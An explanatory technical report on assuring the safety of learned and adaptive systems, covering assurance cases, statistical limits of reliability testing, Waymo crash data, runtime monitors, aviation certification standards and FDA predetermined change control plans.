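Software can reliably repeat a check, detect a changed result and find every claim that depends on it. If the argument is a formal theorem, software can also confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises. Rushby divides the work so that machines check the reasoning and people judge whether the premises are plausible.

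Whether evidence supports a claim in ordinary language is harder to judge, and the inspection robot provides an example. One claim in its case is that critical radiation always makes the robot enter its emergency mode. The formula beside it is

P ≥ 1 [F (rad = 2 & sw = 2)].

This requires that, with probability 1, the robot is at some point in emergency mode while radiation is critical. A robot could satisfy it after ignoring the first critical reading and responding to the tenth, while one that never met critical radiation would violate it without doing anything wrong. A separate check covers the robot's response to each reading, so the design may well be sound. But the plug-in can only check whether the formula holds, so a person has to notice that the formula and the sentence mean different things.

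Numerical confidence scores do not remove this difficulty. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose reopening a claim when its score falls below a threshold, such as 0.95. Suppose a safety claim depends on ten supporting claims, each scored at exactly 0.95. If the errors in these claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60 per cent, yet none of them would be reopened. The tool would also have to calculate confidence in the top claim, and someone would have to justify the original scores.

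Automatic updating is most credible when engineers anticipated the kind of new evidence, such as a new sensor rate in the underwater vehicle's model. If the system has acquired a new behaviour, the argument may need a new claim, and a template has no placeholder for a danger that nobody considered.

### Who answers for the updated argument

Responsibility is fairly clear with conditional certificates. *WAP* (2021) specifies that safety experts, independent organisations or authorised bodies issue them after a stringent manual check, and the machines only select among the variants these issuers have approved. The issuer can therefore be held responsible for the conditions and the manufacturer for the monitors, as with a conventional product. It is less clear who is responsible when two correctly certified trucks interpret the same guarantee differently. Reich and colleagues assign technical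 responsibility to the follower, because only the follower can act safely if the radio link fails, but this does not settle legal liability.

When software assembles a new argument, a human could approve it before it takes effect, as Calinescu and colleagues suggest for major changes. They also keep past versions for auditors to examine. But nobody can read an assurance case in the two seconds that the underwater vehicle has to find a new configuration. For fast changes, a person can realistically approve only the template, the tools and the permitted range of changes in advance, and review the record later. The certifier then judges the procedure for producing arguments, and the automatic update is evidence that the system followed it. Calling the update a new certificate would wrongly suggest that someone had independently judged it.

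### Arguments that persuade too easily

Rushby concedes that large arguments can look plausible and still contain flaws, and that prescriptive standards at least guarantee a minimum quality. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson raised a more basic objection in 2011, that because of confirmation bias, people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. She argued that they should look for ways the system could be unsafe.

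The best-known example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the safety case had missed the dangers behind the fire, and that the people who prepared it had already assumed the aircraft was safe. In 2006, William Greenwell, John Knight and colleagues surveyed real safety arguments and used the faulty reasoning they found to help build a catalogue of fallacies. This shows that such flaws occur in practice, but not that explicit safety cases lead to worse decisions than prescribed processes. The arguments behind prescribed processes aren't written down, so nobody can inspect them.

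Formal checking answers part of the criticism because it exposes gaps in the logic regardless of what the engineer hopes to find, but it cannot correct a biased choice of premises. Monitoring in service helps more with premises, since a monitor can record that an assumption is false even if everyone involved believes it. However, a tool that tries one configuration after another until the evidence fits the template would automate confirmation bias, unless it also kept the failures and showed them to someone with the authority to stop the system.

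## What operating experience can show, and what survives a change

An assurance case depends on its premises, and the people who judge those premises can all make the same mistake. Operating experience can help, because running for long enough without causing harm is some evidence that a system is safe, even if nobody identified every hazard. But collecting enough experience can take a very long time, and the system may change before then.

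### Where one in a billion comes from

The limit of about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour, goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. According to the FAA, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that hazards in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. Systems should therefore cause no more than one severe accident in ten million hours. Because checking that all the hazards together stayed below this figure proved impractical, the regulators assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, one in a billion hours.

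Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a failure at this rate has about a 10 per cent chance of occurring at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. If the aircraft had 100 such failure conditions, all at the limit, the fleet would suffer about ten catastrophic failures in that time, so the requirement is not absurdly strict.

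The FAA treats the figure as a tool for analysing hazards that engineers can control statistically, such as combinations of part failures, not as a target for accident rates. An applicant whose calculation meets the limit still does not comply if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

### How long a test would have to run

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of p per hour, and what happens in one hour does not affect the next. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is (1 − p)^t, which is almost exactly e^(−pt) when p is small. The tester wants a system with rate p or worse to have at most a probability c of passing. Setting e^(−pt) equal to c gives

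t = −ln(c)/p.

For 95 per cent confidence, c is 0.05 and −ln(c) is about 3, so the test must last about 3/p hours. Applied to the FAA's limits, the formula gives:

| Worst effect of the failure | Permitted rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

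A thousand units running day and night would need 342 years to accumulate the 3 billion hours in the last row. If one failure occurred during the test, the required total would rise to about 4.7 billion hours.

### Why finding and fixing faults is not enough

Engineers can repair each fault they find, record how the failure rate falls, and extrapolate, but this may not avoid such long tests. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from a real program. Between the first repair and the sixth, its probability of failure per input fell from 98 per cent to 0.08 per cent. If the trend continued, the program's probability of failure during a ten-hour flight would meet a limit of 10⁻⁹ after 23 repairs. But finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

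Littlewood and Strigini explain that the faults causing frequent failures tend to appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and repairing it improves the program less. They cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one.

They similarly conclude that an observer who starts with no opinion about a system and sees it run for 1,000 hours of testing without failure should give it only a 50 per cent chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure. A good record for the development method helps only a little. If all ten earlier projects using the method succeeded, an observer who again started with no opinion should give the next one an 11/12 chance of success, or about 92 per cent.

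Faster computers have since made much longer simulated tests possible, but Littlewood and Strigini note in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that the main doubt then becomes whether the simulator and the software that checks the test results are correct. They also write that the limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the available evidence, rejecting a common reading of their earlier paper as setting a fixed numerical limit.

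Road vehicles need less testing because the benchmark, human driving, is less demanding. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the formula requires about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. If the vehicles were 20 per cent safer than human drivers, showing that they were safer at all would take about 5 billion miles, during which around 43 people would die. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot demonstrate safety before vehicles go on sale.

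### Why a change restarts the count

The formula assumes that p stays the same throughout the test. If engineers change the software after 200 million miles, those miles are evidence about the old version's rate. The new version has its own rate, and the formula does not relate the two. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore requires test evidence for a reliability claim to come from the same software version, and requires some road testing of each new version. A developer who updated the 100-car fleet every month would never complete the 12.5 years of testing on one version.

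Operating experience with an earlier version of a system can support claims about a new version only with an extra premise that links the two. One such premise is that the dangerous failures depend mainly on a part that has not changed. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest this for vehicles whose learned driving software keeps changing while the safety monitor stays fixed. They call it only a first approximation, because new driving software can present the monitor with new kinds of failure.

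Another premise is that the new version is no worse than the old one. Engineers often believe this after a careful update but are rarely certain, so the calculation has to include their doubt.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian methods start with a probability for each possible failure rate and revise these probabilities as evidence arrives. When failures are very rare, the starting probabilities strongly affect the result, and few assessors can justify a complete set. In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only the beliefs they can defend. The method then uses the starting probabilities that fit those beliefs and give the least favourable result.

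Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent confident, before any road testing, that a vehicle is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. Simulation and proofs about a simple safety system might support this confidence. Let p be the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile, and let q be a hundredth of that. For a record without deaths, the least favourable case is a 90 per cent chance that the vehicle's rate is exactly q and a 10 per cent chance that it is just above p. The second rate is just above p because an unacceptable vehicle is hardest to detect when it is only slightly worse than human drivers.

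The odds in the vehicle's favour start at 9 to 1. After n miles without a death, they become 9 × e^((p − q)n) to 1. Confidence of 95 per cent means odds of 19 to 1, so the vehicle needs

n = ln(19/9)/(p − q) ≈ 69 million miles.

This is a quarter of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock's method requires. But if the assessor starts with 10 per cent confidence, the initial odds are 1 to 9 and the requirement rises to 476 million. The reduction comes entirely from the initial belief, so a certifier has to examine the evidence for that belief as carefully as the mileage.

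With the same 90 per cent belief, a single death raises the distance required by Zhao and colleagues' formula from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. They assume that no vehicle can do better than one death in 10¹⁵ miles, since tyres and engines can fail. Once a death has occurred, the least favourable case is that a good vehicle would have been almost perfect, so the death is strong evidence that this vehicle is not good.

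### A new version believed to be no worse

Zhao and colleagues extend the method to two versions. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor has some confidence that the new one is no worse. To reach 95 per cent confidence that the new version is at least as safe as human drivers, it must drive the following distance without a death:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed |
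|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | more than 170 million |

The last figure is higher than the 69 million that the old version needed from the start because the two assessments begin with different beliefs. The assessor had direct grounds for thinking that the old version was 100 times safer than people, but has only the comparison with the old version as evidence for the new one. If the original grounds, such as proofs about the safety system, still apply after the update, it is better to say so directly than to rely on the comparison alone.

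An extremely good record for the old version can even count against the new version in this calculation. The more miles the old version drives without a death, the more likely it is to have been almost perfect. If the assessor has some doubt about the update, the new version is then more likely to be worse than the old one.

Doubts also add up over frequent updates, just as the risk of error does when a system repeats an acceptance test. If each of 20 updates independently has a 99 per cent probability of not making the vehicle worse, the probability that none of them did is only about 82 per cent. It is therefore better to compare each version directly with one well-tested version.

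A change of surroundings also raises the question of how much earlier evidence still counts. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider an unchanged vehicle that moves from winter to summer driving. Difficult situations are less common in summer, which supports 90 per cent confidence that the vehicle will do no worse. Even so, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones. More winter driving raises confidence, but only towards a limit set by the initial beliefs. They leave applying this newer version of the method to software updates for future work.

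Developers can also limit the harm while evidence accumulates. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, in which a developer deploys vehicles in stages and uses their record of safe operation to predict the risk over a limited future period.

### 271 million driverless miles

The largest body of evidence comes from Waymo, which runs a driverless ride-hailing service in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with police-reported crashes of human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault. It adjusts the human crash rate to reflect where its cars drive, since some parts of a city have more crashes than others. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes,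 because about 32 per cent of them go unreported.

Rates in the table below are per million miles. The last column applies the formula for 95 per cent confidence to a single software release. The death rate is the 2013 national figure, so it is only a rough guide to these cities.

| Outcome of the crash | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Miles a release must drive without such a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
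| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% | 0.8 million |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% | 1.9 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% | 14 million |
| Death | 0.01 | Not reported separately | – | 275 million |

Waymo vehicles had only about three serious-injury crashes, compared with 58 expected from human drivers. But even at the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval, Waymo's rate would be about 85 per cent below the human one. At the national rate, human drivers would be expected to cause only about three deaths over the same distance, and Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough to detect a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes.

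The reduction also varied by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars were involved in 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404. The reduction for rear-end crashes was smaller, from 169 to 88. For head-on crashes in which an airbag opened, the counts were 9 and 13, too close to establish a difference. The comparison excludes freeways, and none of the cities has much snow.

Waymo produced this analysis itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require and publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculations. One weakness is that the human benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles that partly addresses this. Waymo had 86 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 90 per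 cent fewer injury claims than recent human-driven cars with modern safety features.

### What happens to the software updates

Waymo changed its software and hardware during these 271 million miles, but its main analysis combines all the releases. Waymo argues that dividing the miles by release would make the results less precise, and that researchers routinely combine different manufacturers' versions of a technology such as automatic braking. Combining releases is reasonable for measuring how the service as a whole has affected road safety, but it does not establish that the current release is safe.

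Suppose the latest release had driven 10 million miles and caused serious injuries at twice the human rate. It would have had about four serious-injury crashes. The combined total for all versions would be about seven instead of three, still 88 per cent below the human benchmark. The combined record could therefore look good even if the latest update were dangerous.

The fleet is now large enough to check each release on its own for harm less severe than death. It drove at least 15 million miles a month in the first half of 2026. At that rate, a release could cover the 14 million miles in the serious-injury row in about a month, but the 275 million miles for deaths would take a year and a half. Injury crashes of any kind would reveal a large deterioration within days. These checks happen after the public has been exposed to the release, so Waymo relies on a separate approval process that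 tests each new configuration before deployment.

The combined record of all versions is better evidence about the process that produces them than about any one version. Operating conditions have also changed. Waymo said, in a statement quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), that its results held up as it expanded into airport service and had reached statistical significance in Atlanta, which has its own road layouts and traffic patterns. A process that has repeatedly produced safe releases deserves some confidence in the next one, provided the next change is similar to earlier ones. Littlewood and Strigini warn that software engineers have no accepted way to measure that similarity.

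### Can proof, redundancy and monitoring fill the gap?

Engineers can add a runtime monitor instead of relying on testing alone. Suppose a controller gives a dangerous command once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor misses one dangerous command in 100,000. Ordinary testing can support both figures. If the two failures are independent, the system fails once in a billion hours (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁹ per hour).

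The calculation assumes that failures are independent, and testing cannot establish this at such low rates. Butler and Finelli give the example of programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, two of them would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would still probably reveal no joint failure.

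Programs written by separate teams can still fail together, because some inputs are difficult for everyone. Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are difficult, and each of two programs fails on a random tenth of those and on nothing else. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000, so if their failures were independent, both would fail on one input in a million. They actually fail together on 1% × 10% × 10% of inputs, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times as many. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs, and joint failures were far more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently.

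For physical equipment, the FAA expects engineers to look directly for shared causes of failure. They check whether parts in the same area could damage each other, whether an outside event such as a burst tyre could disable several at once, and whether the parts share an error in specification or maintenance. Such checks are also useful for a controller and monitor, which may both rely on the same faulty sensor.

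Proof can support a different claim, that a simple monitor has no relevant faults. The system then fails only if the controller fails and this claim about the monitor is false. If an assessor is 99.9 per cent confident in the claim, the expected failure rate with the controller above is at most 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per hour, even if a faulty monitor misses everything. The assessor no longer has to assume that the two fail on different inputs, but must still assume that a faulty monitor would not tend to come with a worse controller, since one badly run project could produce both. Littlewood and Strigini favour collecting evidence about this "probability of perfection", but complain that nobody systematically records how often a supposedly proven property turns out to be false.

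Learning can also make a controller's failures depend on its monitor's, even if the two were independent at first. Suppose a controller gives a dangerous command once in 10,000 hours and its monitor catches 99 per cent of them, so one gets through every million hours. Engineers then retrain the controller on the cases that the monitor caught, and it stops making those mistakes. Its dangerous commands fall to one in a million hours, but the monitor misses all of them. Anyone who multiplied the new rate by the monitor's old miss rate of 1 per cent would predict that one gets through every 100 million hours, when the true rate is still one in a million.

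## How aviation authorities treat systems that learn

Nobody can measure a failure rate of one per billion hours before an aircraft enters service, so aviation authorities judge software largely by how its developers built and checked it.

### From a hazard to a line of code

In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) show how four standards connect. Under ARP4754, engineers break the aircraft's functions down into systems, and these into pieces of hardware and software. Under ARP4761, they assess what would happen if each function failed. They use that assessment to assign each piece a design assurance level, from A, if its failure could be catastrophic, to E, if it would have no effect on safety. Hardware developers follow DO-254, and software developers follow DO-178C, which sets 71 objectives at level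 A, 62 at level C, 26 at level D and none at level E.

Many of these objectives concern tracing. If a drone's software must abandon a delivery when the battery falls below 20 per cent, a reviewer can trace that requirement to a single "if" statement in the code, and trace the statement back to the requirement. Two tests, at 25 and 15 per cent, run both branches. If the tests for all the requirements leave some code unexecuted, either the tests are inadequate, a requirement is missing or the program does something nobody asked for. Level C requires tests to execute every statement, and level A requires them to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

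A trained network can satisfy these rules as written without achieving their purpose. Its code is mostly a loop of multiplications and additions, and the same code could recognise runways or cats depending on the weights. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100 per cent coverage. Cofer (2023) adds that neither the weights nor the lines of code represent design choices traceable to a requirement. A developer can trace the code to a description of the network but no further, because the weights come from training. Wilkinson and colleagues found a similar problem with adaptive gains in their 2016 study of the DO-178C objectives.

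### What the formal-methods supplement permits

DO-333, a supplement published with DO-178C in 2011, lets developers replace many reviews and tests with mathematical proof or exhaustive analysis. They must use a notation with a precise mathematical meaning and justify every assumption. The method must also be sound, meaning it never reports that a property holds when it doesn't. If developers prove a property of the source code, they must show that the compiled program preserves it. They still have to run some tests on the actual hardware.

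The supplement also allows developers to omit coverage measurement if they show that they have fully verified each requirement, that the requirements are complete, and that the program contains no unintended data flows or unneeded code.

A network verifier could in principle supply evidence of this kind, but developers would have to account for rounding errors to satisfy the soundness rule. Completeness is a bigger obstacle. Engineers can specify everything a small numerical network should do, but they have no formal definition of what a pedestrian looks like. A proof about a perception network can therefore be admissible under DO-333 without fully establishing that the network is safe.

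### The FAA's separate paths for learned and learning systems

The FAA does not think that learned components need new regulations. Its existing rules require each system to perform its intended function and keep the effects of failure acceptable, whether people wrote the software or a computer trained it. Developers lack an accepted way to show that learned components meet these requirements. In its 2024 roadmap, the agency therefore proposes to start with uses where failure does little harm, gain experience from individual projects, and write general guidance afterwards.

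Learned components stay fixed in service, and the FAA acknowledges that having to assure every retrained version limits how often developers can update them. It wants future methods to include "sufficient and proportional strategies to assure the safety of a revision", which could allow less work for smaller revisions.

The FAA offers no route to approval for learning components, which change in service. It suggests that they may require new regulations, for example on active monitoring or recurrent certification, and gives work on them a lower priority. In 2024 it expected such systems to remain at the earliest stage of research for more than three years. It thought that internationally agreed methods for highly critical learned systems, which do not change in service, might be possible in three to five years.

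The FAA's roadmap scheduled drafts of a policy statement and a policy memo for the end of 2024, and position papers on particular uses for early 2026. It gave no date for advisory circulars, which the agency normally uses to set out accepted ways to comply. For individual projects, the FAA relies on issue papers, which record what evidence it will accept from a particular applicant.

It is also studying a more general alternative to DO-178C, called the Overarching Properties. An applicant would have to establish three things:

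- Intent: the defined behaviour is what the aircraft and its users need.
- Correctness: the product behaves as defined under foreseeable conditions.
- Innocuity: anything in the product beyond the defined behaviour has no unacceptable effect.

The FAA regards innocuity as the largest challenge for AI. Developers of conventional software look for unneeded code, but a neural network has no separate unneeded parts that an engineer could remove.

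*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a study for the agency, applies the approach to an imagined system that steers an aircraft to the runway's centre line after touchdown. Networks estimate the aircraft's sideways distance and heading from camera images, and the flight management system and autopilot do the steering. After an earlier trial at level D, the researchers assigned this system level A to test their arguments rigorously. They call the results promising but say the approach needs more work before it is robust and practical across different levels of risk. Their report is not FAA policy, and it concerns networks trained on labelled examples before use.

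Another line of research is runtime assurance, an architecture standardised in ASTM F3269, in which a backup takes over when the main system becomes unsafe. The FAA asks why a backup that can guarantee safety isn't the main system. The usual answer is that the backup isn't useful enough. For example, the automatic pull-up in Auto GCAS stops a fighter jet from hitting the ground, but it can't fly the mission.

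### A neural network that recommends a cruising altitude

The equipment maker Collins Aerospace ran the first project to test this route. It replaced a slow conventional algorithm with a small neural network in its Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests the best altitude to the pilot. Collins chose a level D function because a wrong suggestion would do little harm and the pilot always makes the decision.

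Collins gave the FAA a paper describing the network's structure and intended conditions of use, its training data and process, and test results on its accuracy and reliability. They then agreed how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness requirements. The FAA recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, which applies to several of the agency's technical standard orders (minimum standards for equipment). According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, being only part of a larger program did not lower the assurance level the network had to meet.

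Kyle Ford of Collins said in a panel discussion that the company had worked with the FAA for more than a year to test the path to certification, using a function that was not new (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*).

Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that developers can certify new machine-learning algorithms under existing processes, but the project supports a narrower conclusion. An issue paper settles what evidence the FAA will accept and does not by itself approve an installed product. The task was also unusually easy to check, because the old algorithm supplies the right answer for any input. Engineers can compare the new algorithm's output with that answer as often as they like and repeat the comparison automatically after retraining. No such reference exists for a network that detects obstacles on a runway. At level D, DO-178C also requires neither tracing to the source code nor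 structural coverage, so Collins did not have to solve the two problems that make networks hardest to fit into the standard.

### EASA's levels and learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began with general guidance and expected applications to follow. EASA (2026) sorts AI systems by how much a human still does:

| Level | Role of the AI | Role of the human |
|---|---|---|
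| 1 | Helps to gather or analyse information, or supports a decision | Decides and acts |
| 2 | Cooperates with the human and takes some decisions or actions automatically | Oversees the system |
| 3 | Carries out automated operations | Intervenes little or not at all in real time |

Level 0 covers information processing that has no link to decisions. These levels are separate from the design assurance levels. The cruise-altitude adviser would be Level 1 with assurance level D. An adviser whose mistakes could cause a collision would also be Level 1, but it might need assurance level A. EASA initially accepts no trained components at assurance levels A or B, so an adviser that needs level A would be ineligible even with a human in the cockpit.

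EASA set out its technical expectations in Issue 02 of its concept paper on AI, published in March 2024. The paper is not binding, but EASA can apply the paper's objectives to a particular project. The paper's central idea is learning assurance, the planned work of finding and correcting errors in the learning process until the network meets its requirements and performs well enough on new inputs.

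The work follows a W-shaped path. Engineers write requirements for the network, collect and check the data, train the network and verify the result. Then they build the trained network into the aircraft's software or hardware and verify it again. The second check is necessary because engineers usually train the network on powerful computers with different software. For example, if they reduce the weights from 32 bits to 8 to fit the aircraft's processor, they must show that this has not degraded the network's behaviour. They must also record how they produced each version, from the raw data onwards, so that an investigator can trace an error to its source.

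One objective requires a numerical limit on how the network will perform on inputs it has never seen. The margin used earlier for accepting updates, √(ln(1/β)/2N), gives a simple limit. To reduce this margin to a tenth of a percentage point at 95 per cent confidence, engineers would need about 1.5 million independent test examples drawn from the conditions the network will meet. Even that margin is equivalent to one error in 1,000 inputs, which helps explain why EASA has kept trained components out of the most critical functions.

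### Monitoring the operating domain

EASA distinguishes the operating domain of the whole system from a more detailed one for the trained component. A landing aid might be approved for use in daylight with at least 5 kilometres of visibility. For its camera network, engineers would also need to specify the angle of the sun, dirt on the lens and the width of the runway in pixels. Werner and colleagues propose tables that give the range and distribution of each quantity and link it to the system's domain. Engineers then use the same description to decide what training data to collect, whether the data are complete, and how the component should handle inputs from outside the domain.

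Checking the range of each quantity separately is easy but can miss unfamiliar combinations. If the training images included low sun and wet runways but never in the same image, an image of low sun glaring off a wet runway would pass both checks. Engineers therefore need to describe how the quantities vary together.

The agency also expects applicants to explain how they will detect declining performance and changes in the data after deployment. It wants systems to record data for this monitoring, continuing safety assessment and accident investigations. These records can show that a network needs retraining, but collecting them doesn't mean the network may retrain itself.

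### The state of the European rules

EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and includes supervised learning, in which people label the training examples, and unsupervised learning, in which the computer finds patterns without labels. A second proposal, planned for 2026, is to apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation.

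Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. As of September, EASA had not yet published its responses (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*).

On 3 June 2026, EASA released proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. This version would extend the guidance to reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and knowledge (EASA, 2026). It also covers Level 3, including operations in which the human user is remote or absent.

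Adding reinforcement learning does not in itself permit learning in service, because the term refers to a method of learning that can be used before or during service. Developers can train a controller by reinforcement in a simulator, freeze it and submit the frozen version for approval. A Level 3 system can likewise act without a human even if its software never changes.

### The joint standard that is still a draft

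DO-178C works internationally because both the FAA and EASA accept it. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two standards bodies, has been working since 2019 on a counterpart for machine learning, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. As of early December 2026, it remains unpublished.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA based on the seventh draft, sets out the scope of the standard's first edition. The edition applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to air traffic systems. It covers only "non-adaptive" components that learn from labelled examples before use, and only up to assurance level C, so developers may not use it if the safety assessment calls for level A or B. It also excludes information security and human factors.

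The draft treats one or more trained models, together with the data processing they need, as a single "machine learning constituent". Its objectives cover:

- the constituent's requirements and architecture;
- the collection, preparation and division of the data;
- the design and training of the model;
- validation of the requirements and verification of the data and trained model;
- the transfer of the model to aircraft software or hardware without loss of performance.

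The number of objectives and the evidence required depend on how serious a failure would be. DO-178C and DO-254 still apply to the finished software and hardware, so the new standard covers the steps between the system's requirements and the weights.

Progress on the standard has been slow. SAE's first ballot closed in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's page for working group WG-114 now gives a target of 31 December 2026. A study of what the standard would need to cover reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

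Publishing the standard would not guarantee that the authorities accept it. EASA worried that it might arrive too late to support EASA's own rules. The FAA has a more fundamental objection, which is that the draft concentrates on the development process, while the agency wants evidence about the finished network. Under the FAA's approach, applicants would have to state requirements for properties such as the network's expected error, its sensitivity to small input changes and the completeness of its data, then show that the deployed system meets them. The FAA has the stronger position on retraining, because a careful process can still produce a bad version, and only examining that version will reveal the problem. But a process standard helps with faults that tests are unlikely to find, such as mislabelled images that appear in both the training and the test data.

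### Learning in service and retraining on the ground

The documents agree more closely than the debate about process might suggest.

| Document | Learning in service | Retraining between releases |
|---|---|---|
| FAA roadmap (2024) | A research topic that may need new regulations | Allowed, with safety assurance for every new version |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 (2024) | Outside the initial scope, which is limited to training before use | Requires a record of how developers produced each version; changes to the computing platform or development environment need an impact analysis |
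| ED-324/ARP6983, 2025 draft | Excluded | A deployed model counts as software that is either qualified or not |

The last entry implies that a retrained model would need its own qualification. EASA's public summaries of NPA 2025-07 and proposed Issue 03 do not mention learning in service or retraining. Its 2026 overview, however, lists configuration control and change management among the things authorities should examine, and warns that systems may be sensitive to model updates.

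### The case for freezing, and its cost

Ford's argument for freezing is "Same input, same output every time", but EUROCAE's working group describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". Ford is right about a frozen network of the kind Collins built, which performs fixed arithmetic. It is still uncertain whether the network's output for a new input will be correct, but freezing ensures that test results, incident reports and proofs all concern the same network. An engineer who finds a fault in the network on one aircraft also knows that every aircraft with that version has it.

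A network that learns in flight loses these advantages. The FAA warns that such a network could also learn something false, or something true only in unusual conditions, and so become less safe than it was when approved.

One argument against freezing is that better software could prevent harm. EASA accepts that some AI applications improve safety in ways that conventional methods could not. At the panel Evans reports on, Jon Damush, head of the avionics company uAvionix, argued that slow certification can hold back a technology before anyone can demonstrate its safety benefits.

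Whether an update should wait for approval depends partly on how likely it is to make the system worse and how quickly engineers can reverse it. In a hypothetical fleet, the obstacle detector misses ten obstacles a month. Engineers retrain it, and the new version should miss only five, but approval takes a year, so waiting would mean 60 extra misses. However, retraining can also go wrong, and a bad version might miss 100 a month. If a bad version stayed in service all year, installing the update immediately would be better than waiting only if the chance of a bad version were below about 5 per cent. That threshold would rise to about 73 per cent if engineers noticed the problem and restored the old version within a week.

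Fast updates are therefore easiest to defend when failures are frequent enough to notice and mild enough to tolerate for a week. They are hard to defend when failures are catastrophic. If an update raised their rate from one in a billion flight hours to one in ten million, a fleet flying three million hours a year would go more than three years on average before the first. This supports the regulators' decision to start with less critical functions, an approach the AIA, a US aerospace industry association, also favours.

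Most of the benefit in this example comes from retraining on the ground, which freezing permits. The authorities' caution has a real drawback when an aircraft has just lost part of a wing, because only learning in flight could help it then. But damage is also most likely to break the assumptions behind proofs about adaptive controllers and backups, so the evidence is weakest in the case where learning in flight could help most.

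Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby Aviation, which is developing air taxis, sees "a sweet spot between static and self-learning systems", in which developers periodically update a trained model without full recertification. He adds that regulators and industry have yet to define how this would work. They would have to agree in advance which changes qualify and what tests each new version must pass.

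## Approving changes in advance in medicine, road vehicles and EU law

Medical regulators already have a procedure much like the one Durand wants for aviation. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a medical device, it can also authorise a predetermined change control plan, which lets the manufacturer make the planned changes without applying again. Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the FDA asks that a plan for AI software include the planned changes, the method for making and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. It reissued the guidance in August 2025 and still asks for these three elements.

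### The three parts of a plan

The list of changes should be short, and each change should be specific enough to test. A manufacturer might plan to retrain the software on new data, accept images from more scanners, or improve results for one group within the approved population. The FDA also asks how often updates will happen, whether people or software will install them, and whether every hospital will get the same version. Every change must keep the device within its intended use.

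The modification protocol covers data collection, retraining, testing and release to users. The manufacturer sets the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data away from the people who train the model. It compares each new version with both the original device and the previous version. If a version fails because of a fault in the change, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release that version.

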